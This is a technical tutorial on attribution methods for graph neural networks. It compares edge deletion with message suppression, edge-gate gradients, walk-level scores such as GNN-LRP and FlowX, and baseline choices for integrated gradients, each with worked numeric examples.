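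A user also has to decide how much of an edge to remove. Lu and colleagues remove both arcs of an undirected edge, since removing only one would let messages continue in the other direction. An edge also carries a separate message in each layer. Removing the edge between $a$ and $v$ from both layers of the two-layer sum model changes the output from 4 to −2, a score of 6. Removing it from only one layer gives a score of 3.

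Removing an edge also leaves both of its nodes in the graph, which matters when a readout pools all the nodes. With a sum readout, the one-layer sum model has an output of 4. Deleting the edge between $a$ and $v$ reduces it to 1, because $a$ still contributes its own 3. Deleting $a$ as well reduces it to −2. *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) reports that networks retrained on graphs with few edges left still had relatively high accuracy, because the isolated nodes kept their informative features. On data without node features, removing the isolated nodes made no significant difference. Lu and colleagues warn that deleting nodes while keeping their edges can cause unexpected behaviour, because those edges have missing endpoints.

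### When the two edge removals agree

Di Mauro and colleagues give two conditions that together guarantee that structural deletion and message suppression produce the same output:

- The aggregation absorbs zeros, so adding a message of zero never changes the result. A sum meets this condition. A mean does not, because the extra zero increases the number of values it divides by.
- The coefficients on the surviving messages do not depend on which other edges exist. A fixed coefficient of 1 meets this condition, while degree normalisation and attention violate it.

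The proof is by induction on the layers. Both removals start with the same node features. If the node vectors entering a layer are the same, then so are its messages. The surviving messages keep their coefficients, and the suppressed messages add only zeros, which do not affect the aggregation, so the vectors leaving the layer are also the same. The final node vectors are therefore the same, and a readout that depends only on them gives the same output.

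The sum model and a GIN meet both conditions. The mean model violates the first if we write it as a mean of plain messages, because it doesn't absorb zeros, and the second if we write it as a sum with a coefficient of 1/4 on each message, because those coefficients depend on the other edges. A maximum can also fail. If $v$ took the maximum of its neighbours' messages alone, deleting the edges from $a$ and $b$ would give −2, but suppressing their messages would give $\max(0,0,-2)=0$.

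The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Di Mauro and colleagues construct a layer that violates both by taking a mean and multiplying each message by the number of incoming arcs. The two violations cancel, leaving a plain sum.

When the aggregation is a sum, they also derive an exact formula for the gap in the first layer. Let $E$ be the set of arcs, $U$ the removed arcs, $\psi_{uv}$ the message from $u$ to $v$, and $c_{uv}(E)$ its coefficient when the arcs in $E$ are present. The total arriving at $v$ after structural deletion, minus the total after message suppression, is

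$$\Delta_v=\sum_{(u,v)\in E\setminus U}\big[c_{uv}(E\setminus U)-c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi_{uv}.$$

The sum runs only over the surviving arcs, so the removed message doesn't appear in it. To apply the formula to the mean model, we treat $v$'s own value as a message on a self-loop. Removing the edge from $c$ raises each surviving coefficient from 1/4 to 1/3, an increase of 1/12. The surviving messages 0, 3 and 1 add up to 4, so the gap is $4/12 \approx 0.333$. This matches the difference between the outputs, which are 1.333 after structural deletion and 1 after message suppression. Removing the edge from $a$ instead leaves messages that add up to −1, so the gap is only −0.083.

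A larger change in the coefficients doesn't always produce a larger gap, because positive and negative messages can cancel. In an example from Di Mauro and colleagues, the two messages are 1 and −1 and both coefficients shift by 2, so there is no gap. The formula applies only to the first layer, because after that the two removals have produced different node vectors and therefore different messages.

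They also tried every possible set of removed edges in a small irregular graph and measured the largest gap in the output of several untrained networks. In the table, GraphSAGE is a layer that can aggregate the vectors of a node's neighbours with a sum or a mean, and GATv2 is a revised version of the graph attention network.

| Layer | Absorbs zeros | Coefficients independent of other edges | Largest gap |
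|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | yes | yes | 0 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with a mean | no | yes | 0.410 |

The two GraphSAGE networks have the same weights and differ only in the aggregation, so the mean alone accounts for the gap of 0.410. The numbers show only that breaking either condition can make the two removals give different results. They aren't a basis for ranking the architectures, because the weights are random and there is only one small graph.

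Setting an edge's weight to zero may not have the same effect as removing the edge. *COMBINEX* (2025), which describes a method that explains predictions by changing features and edges, contains a theorem stating that the two are equivalent. The layer in the theorem divides by the degree, but the proof considers only the removed neighbour's own term, which disappears in both cases, and not the change in the degree. The theorem is correct for software that recomputes the degree from the edge weights, but the mean model is a counterexample if the degree stays fixed.

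### When zero is not neutral

Zeroing a feature and suppressing a message both treat zero as absence, but a zero can be meaningful or have no meaning. When a molecule's features mark each atom's type with a single 1, a row of zeros represents an atom of no element, an input that never appeared in the network's training data. In a graph of words whose features are word vectors, the zero vector doesn't correspond to any word. Using average features instead of zeros can produce impossible mixtures of elements, as SmoothGrad's noise does.

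Zeroing an atom's features also leaves some information about it in the graph. Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking*, tested this with a GIN that predicts solubility. They chose pairs of molecules that share a fragment but have very different predictions, and masked everything outside the fragment. Perfect masking would make the two predictions identical. For pairs in which the rest of each molecule attaches to the fragment at a single point, the predictions differed by 2.81 without masking and by 2.08 with zeroed features.

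The zeroed atoms keep their bonds, so the network still receives the size and shape of the hidden part. They also may not stay at zero, because the small neural network inside a GIN layer can turn a zero vector into a non-zero one. Janisiów and colleagues instead replaced the hidden part with realistic fragments from a chemical database, which reduced the difference to 1.68. This worked for only 88% of the pairs, so the two figures don't describe exactly the same molecules. The remaining difference is still large, which suggests that even realistic replacements don't hide everything.

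Structural deletion has a different problem. It changes a node's degree, which may affect the network's output even when the lost message was irrelevant. Suppose $v$ in the mean model had a fourth neighbour with the feature 0. Its message adds nothing to the total, but deleting its edge would change the output from $2/5=0.4$ to 0.5. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, warn that a network trained only on nodes with many neighbours can become unstable when some nodes have few. They add that many edges may be useful only for normalisation.

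Message suppression keeps the divisor fixed, but this doesn't help a network that sums messages. If every node in the sum model had the feature 1, the output at $v$ would be 4. Suppressing one message would reduce it to 3, the value for a node with two neighbours. Deleting the edge would have the same effect, so either removal can make $v$ appear to have an unfamiliar degree. Schlichtkrull and colleagues therefore caution that a zero vector may be a poor baseline for GNNs in general.

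Their method, GraphMask, replaces an unwanted message with a learned vector instead of zero. For the message $m_{uv}^{(k)}$ from $u$ to $v$ in layer $k$, it computes

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(k)}=z_{uv}^{(k)}\,m_{uv}^{(k)}+\big(1-z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\,b^{(k)}.$$

The gate $z_{uv}^{(k)}$ is 1 to keep the message and 0 to replace it with $b^{(k)}$, a vector that all edges in the layer share. GraphMask learns this vector over a whole dataset while it trains a small network to choose the gates. The edge stays in the graph, so degrees don't change, and the replacement can resemble an ordinary uninformative message.

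The scores still depend on the replacement value. In the mean model, replacing the message from a neighbour with feature $x$ by a value $\beta$ gives a score of $(x-\beta)/4$. Setting $\beta=0$ is message suppression and gives scores of 0.75, 0.25 and −0.5. Setting $\beta=0.5$ changes them to 0.625, 0.125 and −0.625.

A learned replacement can also carry information about the answer. With $\beta=2/3$, replacing all three messages would leave the output at 0.5, and every edge would appear unnecessary. Learning one vector per layer from many graphs makes this less likely, because the same vector has to work for all of them.

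### Which question does each removal answer?

Di Mauro and colleagues argue that neither way of removing an edge is better in general, because each suits different questions. Structural deletion suits questions about a relation in the input. For example, a bank might want to know whether a model would still flag an account without its link to another account. Without that link, the account would have one neighbour fewer, so the effect on its degree belongs in the answer.

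Message suppression fits questions about what an edge carried in the computation that took place, such as how much the words of a cited document contributed to the label of the document that cites it. Structural deletion would mix that contribution with the extra weight that the other citations gain. In the mean model, $c$'s message contributed −0.5 to the output, whereas deleting the edge would raise the output by 0.833. Both numbers are correct. In a GIN, the two methods always give the same result, so a user doesn't have to choose between them.

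Both removals can also take the network outside its training distribution. Structural deletion can create chemically implausible molecules, and message suppression can create internal states that never occurred in training. A large score means that the output is sensitive to the removal, but the edge may have no causal effect on the property the model predicts.

The options for nodes differ in a similar way. Deleting a node shows what the model would predict if the object and its connections didn't exist. Zeroing its features keeps its position and connections and tests the information stored in those features, provided that zero means no information. Replacing them with an average tests what sets the node apart from the rest of the graph. A chemist trying to improve a drug may need none of these, because the chemist usually wants to know which other group of atoms could replace the current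 one. Janisiów and colleagues' replacement fragments address this directly, since each produces a complete molecule with its own prediction.

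## How can a gradient be taken with respect to an edge?

A derivative measures the effect of a small change, but an edge is either present or absent. The usual solution is to attach a number $g_{uv}$, an edge gate, to each arc and multiply the message from $u$ to $v$ by it. A gate of 1 leaves the network as it was, and a gate of 0 blocks the message. He and colleagues define the edge gradient as the derivative of the output with respect to the gate, at the value the gate has in the original graph:

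$$\text{gradient}_{uv}=\left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial g_{uv}}\right|_{g=1}.$$

With a gate on each edge, the sum model outputs $3g_a+g_b-2g_c$, so the three edges score 3, 1 and −2, the same as under occlusion. By the chain rule, an edge's gradient is its message multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that message. This is gradient times input applied to messages, and one backward pass computes it for every edge.

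### Gates before and after averaging

In the mean model, the scores depend on where the gate enters the calculation. A gate placed after the averaging scales a message but leaves the divisor at 4. A gate placed before it acts as the weight of the edge, so it also changes the divisor:

$$F_{\text{after}}=\frac{3g_a+g_b-2g_c}{4},\qquad F_{\text{before}}=\frac{3g_a+g_b-2g_c}{1+g_a+g_b+g_c}.$$

In the second formula, the edge from a neighbour with feature $x$ has the gradient $(x-0.5)/4$, where 0.5 is the current average.

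| Edge | Gate after averaging | Message suppression | Gate before averaging | Structural deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ to $v$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.833 |
| $b$ to $v$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| $c$ to $v$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.625 | −0.833 |

The gradient reproduces message suppression exactly when the gate is applied after averaging, but only approximates structural deletion when the gate is applied before averaging, because the output is then nonlinear in the gate. If only $a$'s gate varies, the output is $(3g_a-1)/(3+g_a)$ and its slope is $10/(3+g_a)^2$. The slope falls from 1.11 when the gate is closed to 0.625 when it is open, while deletion changes the output by the average slope, 0.833.

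Gradients from the gate before averaging also can't divide the output among the edges. They always sum to 0 when $v$'s self-loop has a gate too, because multiplying every gate by the same factor leaves a weighted average unchanged. Here, the three scores add up to 0.125, and the self-loop would score −0.125.

The same choice arises in a GCN, whose formula divides by degrees that come from the adjacency matrix. The gate acts before the normalisation if the software recomputes the degrees from the gated matrix, and after it if the software treats the degrees as constants. With the exact GCN weights and one gate for both directions of an edge, the edge between $b$ and $v$ scores 0.35 with constant degrees and 0.18 with recomputed ones. An "edge gradient" for a GCN is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies whether the degrees are recomputed or held constant.

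### Models that accept no edge weights

Some layers, such as GAT, have no place for an edge weight in their formula, and the graph only determines which neighbours enter the softmax. A gate can instead multiply the attention weight $\alpha_{vu}$ after the softmax, or the term $\exp(s_{vu})$ inside it. In the earlier attention example, where $a$ has a raw score of 1 and the output is 1.25, $b$'s edge has a gradient of 0.17 with the first gate and −0.04 with the second. These signs match those of message suppression and structural deletion, respectively. Multiplying the raw score $s_{vu}$ would be a mistake, because a closed gate would give $\exp(0)=1$ and the neighbour would keep a positive weight.

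Another approach differentiates with respect to the message itself. *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods* (Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki, 2021) does this for a gated graph neural network, which updates each node with a recurrent unit. The method adds up the derivatives over all entries of the message and both directions of the edge. Unlike a gate's derivative, this score does not include the size of the message. In the sum model, it would be 1 for all three edges, as with saliency for node features.

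An undirected edge has two arcs, each with its own gate. In the one-layer examples, the arc from $v$ to $a$ has a gradient of 0 because its message arrives at $a$ and the output is read at $v$. If both arcs share a single gate instead, the derivative with respect to that gate is the sum of the two arc gradients, which is one way to score the whole edge.

### Gradients of absent edges

An absent edge also has a gradient, taken with its gate at 0. Suppose a node $d$ has the feature 5 and no edge to $v$. In the mean model with the gate applied before averaging, the missing edge from $d$ to $v$ has a gradient of $(5-0.5)/4=1.125$, higher than that of any real edge. Adding the edge would raise the output by 0.9, from 0.5 to 1.4.

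This score does not belong in an explanation of how the model reached 0.5, because $d$ contributed nothing. Multiplying each gradient by the value of its gate removes it, giving absent edges a score of 0 and leaving the scores of present edges unchanged.

Gradients of absent edges are useful for finding changes to a graph that would alter the prediction. Most work on them concerns adversarial attacks, small, deliberate changes to an input that make a model fail. *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (2022) describes one such attack, Metattack, which repeatedly changes the edge with the most significant gradient and recomputes the gradients, until it reaches a limit on the number of changes. These gradients could also help someone decide which new link in a network to test first. They are less useful for molecules, because many of the missing edges would be chemically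 impossible bonds.

Software often stores only the edges that exist, so a missing edge has no gate to differentiate. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) notes that this limited an earlier attack, GradArgmax, to deleting edges. A full adjacency matrix provides a gradient for every pair of nodes but needs far more memory. For Cora, it has about 7.3 million entries, one for each ordered pair of nodes, while the graph has only about 10,900 arcs.

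### Do gradients mislead on discrete edges?

*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) argues that gradient methods are unsuitable for explaining GNNs. Saliency maps can mislead even on ordinary inputs, especially where the output has levelled off. The paper argues that adjacency matrices make this worse because a gradient can be very large, but only on a very small interval between 0 and 1. Its method instead learns a soft mask over the edges.

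A steep function of one gate illustrates the problem:

$$F(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-20(g-0.5)}}.$$

Removing the edge reduces the output from almost 1 to almost 0. But the slope is 5 in the middle of the interval and only about 0.001 at $g=1$, so the edge gradient is close to zero for an edge that determines the prediction.

Researchers studying adversarial attacks have raised similar concerns. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019) calls the weakness of plain gradients on 0/1 edges a "local gradient" problem, and *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* criticises attacks that ignore how the gradient varies between 0 and 1. Both discuss integrating the gradient over that interval.

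Ying and colleagues support their argument with tests on synthetic graphs, where GNNExplainer outperformed the alternatives by an average of 17.1%. These alternatives included the gradient of the loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. Later results are more favourable to gradients. On one of the same datasets, where the correct explanation is a house-shaped group of nodes, Kasanishi and colleagues found that saliency recovered 91% of the correct edges. GNNExplainer recovered 87% in their run and 93% in the published result.

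On molecules containing benzene rings, saliency recovered 62% of the ring's edges, compared with 44% for GNNExplainer, which was meant to replace gradients, and 90% for occlusion, which removes edges one at a time. The evidence is indirect because Kasanishi and colleagues differentiate with respect to messages, not gates.

GNNExplainer also depends on gradients, since it finds its mask by gradient descent on edge gates. It uses derivatives at many gate values, while a plain edge gradient uses only the derivative at 1.

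He and colleagues lowered each edge's gate from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and checked whether the gradient changed sign. It did for only a small percentage of edges in node classification, but for almost all edges in graph classification.

If the gradient's sign never changes, removing the edge must move the output in the direction the gradient predicts, although the size of the change can differ. If the sign does change, the output can move the opposite way. Ying and colleagues' objection is therefore much stronger for graph classification than for node classification. The graph classifiers in this test used mean pooling and layer normalisation, which rescales node vectors, and these may have contributed to the sign changes.

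### One score per layer

Even where the gradient is reliable, the scores can add up to more than the output. In the earlier two-edge chain from $u$ to $w$ to $v$, the output is the product of the two gates, $g_{uw}\,g_{wv}=1$. The derivative with respect to each gate is 1, so the two scores add up to 2. Occlusion scores also add up to 2, because deleting either edge reduces the output from 1 to 0.

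More generally, suppose a linear network has $L$ layers and every message travels along a gated arc. Multiplying all the gates by $t$ then multiplies the output by $t^L$, so the edge gradients add up to $L$ times the output. Dividing by $L$ would correct the total in such a network, but not in every network, because a route that includes an ungated self-loop passes through fewer gates. In the two-layer sum model, the edges from $a$, $b$ and $c$ have gradients of 6, 2 and −4. These already add up to the output of 4, because each route from a neighbour to the output uses one edge and one self-loop.

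The double counting disappears if each layer has its own copy of every gate. In the two-edge chain, the output becomes $g^{(1)}_{uw}\,g^{(2)}_{wv}$, where the superscript indicates the layer.

| Arc | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Input level |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ to $w$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $w$ to $v$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each layer's scores now add up to the output. The arc from $w$ to $v$ scores 0 in layer 1 because the second layer overwrites the value the arc delivers. The arc from $u$ to $w$ scores 0 in layer 2 because its message reaches $w$ too late to continue to $v$.

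The input-level gradient is the sum of an edge's layer-wise gradients, so it can hide effects that cancel. Suppose the first layer adds a neighbour's value to $v$ and the second subtracts it. The edge scores 1 in the first layer and −1 in the second, so its input-level score is 0. Deleting the edge from both layers would not change the output either.

Self-loops need scores too, since half of the output in the two-layer sum model arrives through $v$'s self-loop in the second layer.

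### Splitting the output into paths

He and colleagues explain these totals by splitting the output into paths through the layers. They consider a linear network that sums its messages and has no bias terms. If $x_{j_0}$ is the feature vector of the node where a path starts, and the sum runs over all paths that end at $v$, the output is

$$F=\sum_{(j_0,\dots,j_L)} g^{(1)}_{j_0j_1}\cdots g^{(L)}_{j_{L-1}j_L}\;W^{(L)}\cdots W^{(1)}\,x_{j_0}.$$

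Every path crosses a given layer on exactly one arc. Grouping the paths by the arc they use in layer $\ell$ therefore divides the whole output among that layer's arcs. With all gates at 1, the contribution of the arc from $i$ to $j$ is

$$C^{(\ell)}_{ij}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j^{(\ell)}}\;W^{(\ell)}\,h_i^{(\ell-1)},\qquad \sum_{(i,j)}C^{(\ell)}_{ij}=F.$$

The vector $h_i^{(\ell-1)}$ combines everything that reached $i$ in the earlier layers, and the derivative on the left sums over every path from $j$ to the output. Their product therefore covers all the paths through the arc without listing them.

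The formula also explains why layer-wise gradients equal layer-wise occlusion in these networks. A path contains each gate at most once, so the output is linear in that gate. The slope at 1 therefore equals the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Removing several arcs from one layer changes the output by the sum of their scores. This does not hold across layers. In the two-edge chain, removing both arcs that score 1 changes the output by only 1.

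Occlusion here means suppressing a message in one layer while keeping all other weights fixed, so the result also holds in the mean model if the gate comes after the averaging. If the gate comes before the averaging, the result fails even in a single layer, where $a$'s edge has a gradient of 0.625 but a deletion score of 0.833.

Nonlinear functions break the equality too. Suppose a ReLU is applied to the sum of two messages, 1 from $b$ and −2 from $c$. The sum is −1, so the output and both edge gradients are 0, but removing $c$'s message would raise the output to 1. To extend their result to ReLU networks, He and colleagues assume that every ReLU is active independently with the same probability, so that the network behaves on average like a scaled-down linear one. Real activations depend on the input and on each other, so this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly.

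He and colleagues got encouraging experimental results despite the assumption. They trained a four-layer ReLU network to predict each node's distance to the nearest infected node in a random graph. Layer-wise gradients and layer-wise occlusion gave very similar scores in all four layers.

### Scores for whole walks in GNN-LRP

Layer-wise scores still don't show which arcs worked together. Schnake and colleagues therefore score whole walks, which are sequences of nodes with one step for each layer. A walk can stay at a node by using its self-loop. In the two-layer sum model, ten walks end at $v$:

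| Walks | Score of each |
|---|---|
| $a\to v\to v$ and $a\to a\to v$ | 3 |
| $b\to v\to v$ and $b\to b\to v$ | 1 |
| $c\to v\to v$ and $c\to c\to v$ | −2 |
| The four walks that start at $v$ | 0 |

The ten scores add up to 4, the output. Adding the scores of the walks that start at the same node gives 6 for $a$, 2 for $b$, −4 for $c$ and 0 for $v$, which are the gradient-times-input scores of the node features. Adding the scores of the walks that use an arc in a given layer gives that arc's layer-wise gradient. For an input-level edge gradient, a walk counts once for each time it uses the edge, which is why the two-edge chain gives a total of 2.

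Schnake and colleagues derive walk scores from higher-order derivatives. A first-order derivative measures the effect of changing one gate at a time, so it doesn't capture how gates in different layers multiply together. In the two-edge chain, the second derivative $\partial^2F/\partial g_{uw}\,\partial g_{wv}$ is 1, which assigns the output once to the pair of edges. A network with $T$ layers needs derivatives of order $T$, which are hard to compute directly.

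Their simpler method, GNN-GI, avoids high-order derivatives by applying gradient times input repeatedly. It first scores an arc in the last layer. That score depends on the vector of the node where the arc begins, so the method treats the score as a new output and divides it among the arcs entering that node in the layer below. Repeating this step down to the first layer gives the score of one complete walk.

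GNN-GI has two weaknesses. Bias terms in the network can prevent the scores from adding up to the output, and gradients in deep networks are often noisy. GNN-LRP addresses them by replacing each gradient step with a step of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes a prediction backwards by dividing it among the inputs to each neuron. For a GCN, the share that neuron $j$ of node $J$ receives from node $K$ is

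$$R_{jK\dots}=\sum_{k\in K}\frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}\lambda_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,\hat w_{j'k}}\;R_{k\dots},\qquad \hat w=w+\gamma\max(0,w).$$

Here $\lambda_{JK}$ is the weight of the connection, $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $R_{k\dots}$ is the score already propagated to neuron $k$. Setting $\gamma=0$ gives GNN-GI, while a larger $\gamma$ assigns a larger share of the score to positive weights.

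For example, suppose a neuron has inputs 3, 1 and 2 with weights 1, 1 and −1, and has a score of 2 to pass back. With $\gamma=0$, the inputs receive 3, 1 and −2. With $\gamma=1$, they receive 2, 0.67 and −0.67. Both sets of shares add up to 2, but there is less cancellation between positive and negative shares in the second. The explanation of the same network therefore depends on $\gamma$.

To compare the methods, Schnake and colleagues added nodes to an empty graph in the order given by each explanation and averaged the network's output over the additions. A higher average means that the nodes supporting the prediction were added sooner. On an image network treated as a GNN on a grid, GNN-LRP scored 14.04, GNN-GI 12.03 and a random order 7.90. The scores were closer on a two-layer network that classifies the sentiment of sentences, where GNNExplainer scored 20.23, GNN-LRP 20.05 and GNN-GI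 19.95.

### Message flows in FlowX

*FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) also scores walks, which it calls message flows, but it uses removals instead of derivatives. The paper illustrates the need for flows with a traffic jam at a crossroads. Edge scores might show that two roads into the crossroads and two roads out of it matter, but they can't show which road in connects to which road out, and a planner needs to know this to build an overpass.

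The smallest part of a network that can be removed is one layer's copy of an arc, and removing it blocks every flow that passes through it, so a flow can't be removed on its own. FlowX removes these copies one at a time in a random order until none are left. After each removal, it divides the change in output equally among the newly blocked flows. It repeats the process with other random orders, usually 50 in total, and combines the results.

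Equal division can give credit to flows that carried nothing. In the two-layer sum model, removing the second-layer copy of the arc from $a$ to $v$ blocks the flows $a\to a\to v$ and $v\to a\to v$. The output falls by 3, so each flow gets 1.5, although their walk scores are 3 and 0. In other removal orders, an earlier removal blocks only one of the two flows. A plain average over all orders gives 2.5 and 0.5, closer to the walk scores but not equal to them.

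Removals also measure changes where the gradient is zero. Gui and colleagues object, too, that the gradient-times-input scheme behind GNN-LRP may be insensitive to a model's parameters, citing earlier work on saliency maps. They train FlowX to weight early and late removals differently, depending on whether the user wants the parts necessary for a prediction or the parts sufficient for it. The trained scores beat the other methods on most of their nine datasets, but this result doesn't separate the effect of using flows from the effect of training the weights.

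### Adding up the walks in a subgraph

The number of walks grows quickly with depth. In the four-node example, 4 walks end at $v$ after one layer, 10 after two and 28 after three. GNN-LRP needs a separate pass for each walk, so scoring a group of atoms by adding up its walks soon becomes too slow.

In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) compute the same sum in a single backward pass. Walks that share a section also share the corresponding factors, so the method can add up their contributions at every layer instead of following each walk separately.

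For the subgraph containing only $v$ and $a$ in the two-layer sum model, the backward pass starts with a value of 1 at $v$. One layer down, $v$ and $a$ each receive 1. At the input, each receives the sum of these two values, which is 2. Multiplying by the features 0 and 3 gives $2\cdot0+2\cdot3=6$, the total score of the four walks that stay inside the subgraph.

For a subgraph of $|S|$ nodes and a network of $L$ layers, the number of steps falls from about $|S|^L$ to about $L|S|^2$, which is linear in the depth. With five nodes and seven GIN layers, the average time fell from 142 seconds to 0.01 seconds. The result is the same sum, so the speedup involves no approximation.

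This sum ignores any walk that leaves the subgraph, even for one step. In the example, node $a$ alone would score 0, because every walk that reaches the output ends at $v$. Xiong and colleagues therefore also propose a version that includes any walk that visits the subgraph at least once and multiplies its score by $\alpha$ for each position outside the subgraph. With $\alpha=0.5$, the walk $a\to v\to v$ contributes $0.25\cdot3=0.75$ and $a\to a\to v$ contributes $0.5\cdot3=1.5$, so $a$ scores 2.25.

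In the reported tests, $\alpha$ close to 0 worked best on synthetic graphs with a random background. On molecules and sentences, a larger value sometimes ordered the nodes better. The choice of $\alpha$ depends on whether the user cares only about what the subgraph does alone or also about its connections to the rest of the graph.

### Finding the most relevant walk

Sometimes a user wants only the most important walk, such as the route by which an infection reached a node. If every node had a single positive number, an algorithm could build this walk one layer at a time, keeping only the best way to continue from each node.

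Nodes in a GNN usually have vectors with many entries, which makes the search for the best walk harder. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) gives a method that finds the best walk exactly if the walk specifies one neuron at every node. But the score of a node-level walk is the sum of the scores of many such neuron-level walks, and the best continuation from a node can depend on which neurons the earlier part of the walk activated. The paper's method for node-level walks, AMP-ave, averages over the neurons, so its scores are approximate.

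He and colleagues avoid the averaging by storing the full gradient vector for the continuation they keep at each node. They tested both methods on the infection task, using only nodes with a single correct infection path. Their search recovered 99.07% of the correct paths, compared with 91.12% for AMP-ave, and both took about 8 seconds.

They describe their search as exact. It does compute the exact score for a given path, but it can miss the best path because it keeps only one continuation per node. Suppose node $w$ has the vector $(5,6)$, where one starting node supplies the 5 and two others each supply 3 of the 6. One route from $w$ to the output uses only the first entry and another uses only the second, which can happen when different ReLUs are active along them.

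At $w$ the second route scores 6 and the first scores 5, so the search discards the first. The best complete path it can then find through $w$ scores 3, while the path it discarded scores 5. The 99.07% is good evidence that the method works on this task, but the search isn't guaranteed to find the most relevant walk in every network.

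## Where should integrated gradients start on a graph?

In the last section, the steep function of one gate had a gradient close to zero, even though the gate's edge decided the prediction. Integrated gradients avoid this problem because they average the slope as the gate goes from 0 to 1. This average is almost exactly 1, which is the true effect of removing the edge.

Integrated gradients needs a baseline graph and a path from it to the real graph. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on these two graphs, so the choice of baseline determines their total, and the path determines how that total is divided among them.

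### Blank features

The simplest baseline keeps all the edges and sets every node feature to zero. In the mean model, the baseline output is 0 and the scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 0.75, 0.25 and −0.5, the same as gradient times input because the model is linear. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that features far from their baseline get more weight. With the same network but a baseline of 0.5 (the average feature value in the graph), $b$'s score falls to 0.125 and $v$'s changes from 0 to −0.125.

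Since the edges stay in place, the scores leave out anything the network predicts from the graph's shape alone. A network that ignored the features and counted $v$'s neighbours would output 3 at both the baseline and the input, so every node would score 0.

The output at the baseline may also be far from neutral. Suppose a network gives a blank molecule a 0.9 probability of binding to a protein. If it gives a real molecule a probability of 0.97, integrated gradients divides only the 0.07 difference among the atoms, and a few of them may get negative scores merely for being less favourable than a blank.

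In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) solved this problem during training. Their baseline is a molecule whose atom and atom-pair features are all zero. Each training batch of 99 examples contained 33 real molecules, 33 baseline molecules labelled as binding and 33 labelled as not binding. Because the baseline's labels were evenly split, the best prediction for it was 0.5, which the networks learned. The attributions for a molecule with a prediction of 0.97 then sum to 0.47, and those for a molecule with a prediction of 0.02 sum to −0.48.

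Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues use a similar baseline, which they call a null graph. It keeps the rings and chains of the original molecule but puts every atom and bond in an "unspecified" category. Along the path, an atom might change gradually from "unspecified" to "carbon", and its score combines the effects of changing both categories. They added null graphs for 20% of the positive examples to the training data and gave each an equal chance of either label. This discourages the network from predicting a label from the shape of a null graph.

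Both solutions require control over training. If a company already uses a network to screen molecules, retraining it with blank molecules produces a second network, and the explanations apply to the second one. The change to the training data can also be large, since McCloskey and colleagues filled two thirds of each batch with blanks.

*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights of its test networks by hand instead of training them. Each message is the product of three terms, one each for the sender, the receiver and the bond. A node with zero features therefore can't send or receive anything, so zeroing a node's features has the same effect as deleting the node. When all features are zero, the output is 0, which isn't guaranteed for a trained GIN.

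### No edges

To score edges, a user can leave the features alone and start from a graph with no edges. All the edge gates then rise together from 0 to 1. With a common gate value $t$ and the gates applied before averaging, the output of the mean model along this path is

$$F(t)=\frac{3t+t-2t}{1+3t}=\frac{2t}{1+3t}.$$

The 1 in the denominator is $v$'s own self-loop, which has no gate. Differentiating with respect to $a$'s gate alone and then setting all the gates to $t$ gives the integral

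$$\text{IG}_a=\int_0^1\frac{3(1+3t)-2t}{(1+3t)^2}\,dt=\int_0^1\frac{3+7t}{(1+3t)^2}\,dt=\frac79\ln 4+\frac16\approx 1.245.$$

For $b$ and $c$, the numerators are $1+t$ and $-2-8t$. If the gates come after the averaging, the divisor stays at 4, so the slopes are constant and integrating them makes no difference.

| Edge | Gradient, gate before | Integrated gradients, gate before | Integrated gradients, gate after | Structural deletion |
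|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ to $v$ | 0.625 | 1.245 | 0.75 | 0.833 |
| $b$ to $v$ | 0.125 | 0.321 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| $c$ to $v$ | −0.625 | −1.066 | −0.5 | −0.833 |
| Sum | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.167 |

In both versions of integrated gradients, the scores sum to the full output of 0.5, unlike those from the plain gradient or structural deletion. The scores are larger with the gate before averaging because the path begins with $v$ almost alone. With little else to average near $t=0$, the output rises at a rate of 3 as $a$'s gate opens, and this rate falls to 0.625 by the end of the path. Structural deletion misses this early phase because it compares only graphs in which the other edges are fully present.

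The two sums agree only because $v$'s own feature is 0. If it were 2, the output on the full graph would be 1. With the gates before averaging, the output without edges would be 2, the value of $v$ alone, so the edge scores would add up to −1. With the gates after averaging, the output without edges would be $2/4=0.5$, so the scores would add up to 0.5. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore write a separate completeness equation for each kind of gate.

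They also compared the two edge rankings on 11 combinations of a dataset and a GCN or GATv2 network. In nine of them, whichever way they removed edges, the output fell more when they followed the ranking from the matching gate. A user who plans to test an explanation by deleting edges should therefore put the gate before the normalisation.

A graph with no edges still contains its nodes. In the one-layer sum model with a sum readout, the full graph's output is 4 and the unconnected nodes give $0+3+1-2=2$, so the edge scores add up to the remaining 2. For a molecule, the edge scores divide among the bonds the difference between the model's output for the molecule and its output for the same atoms without bonds.

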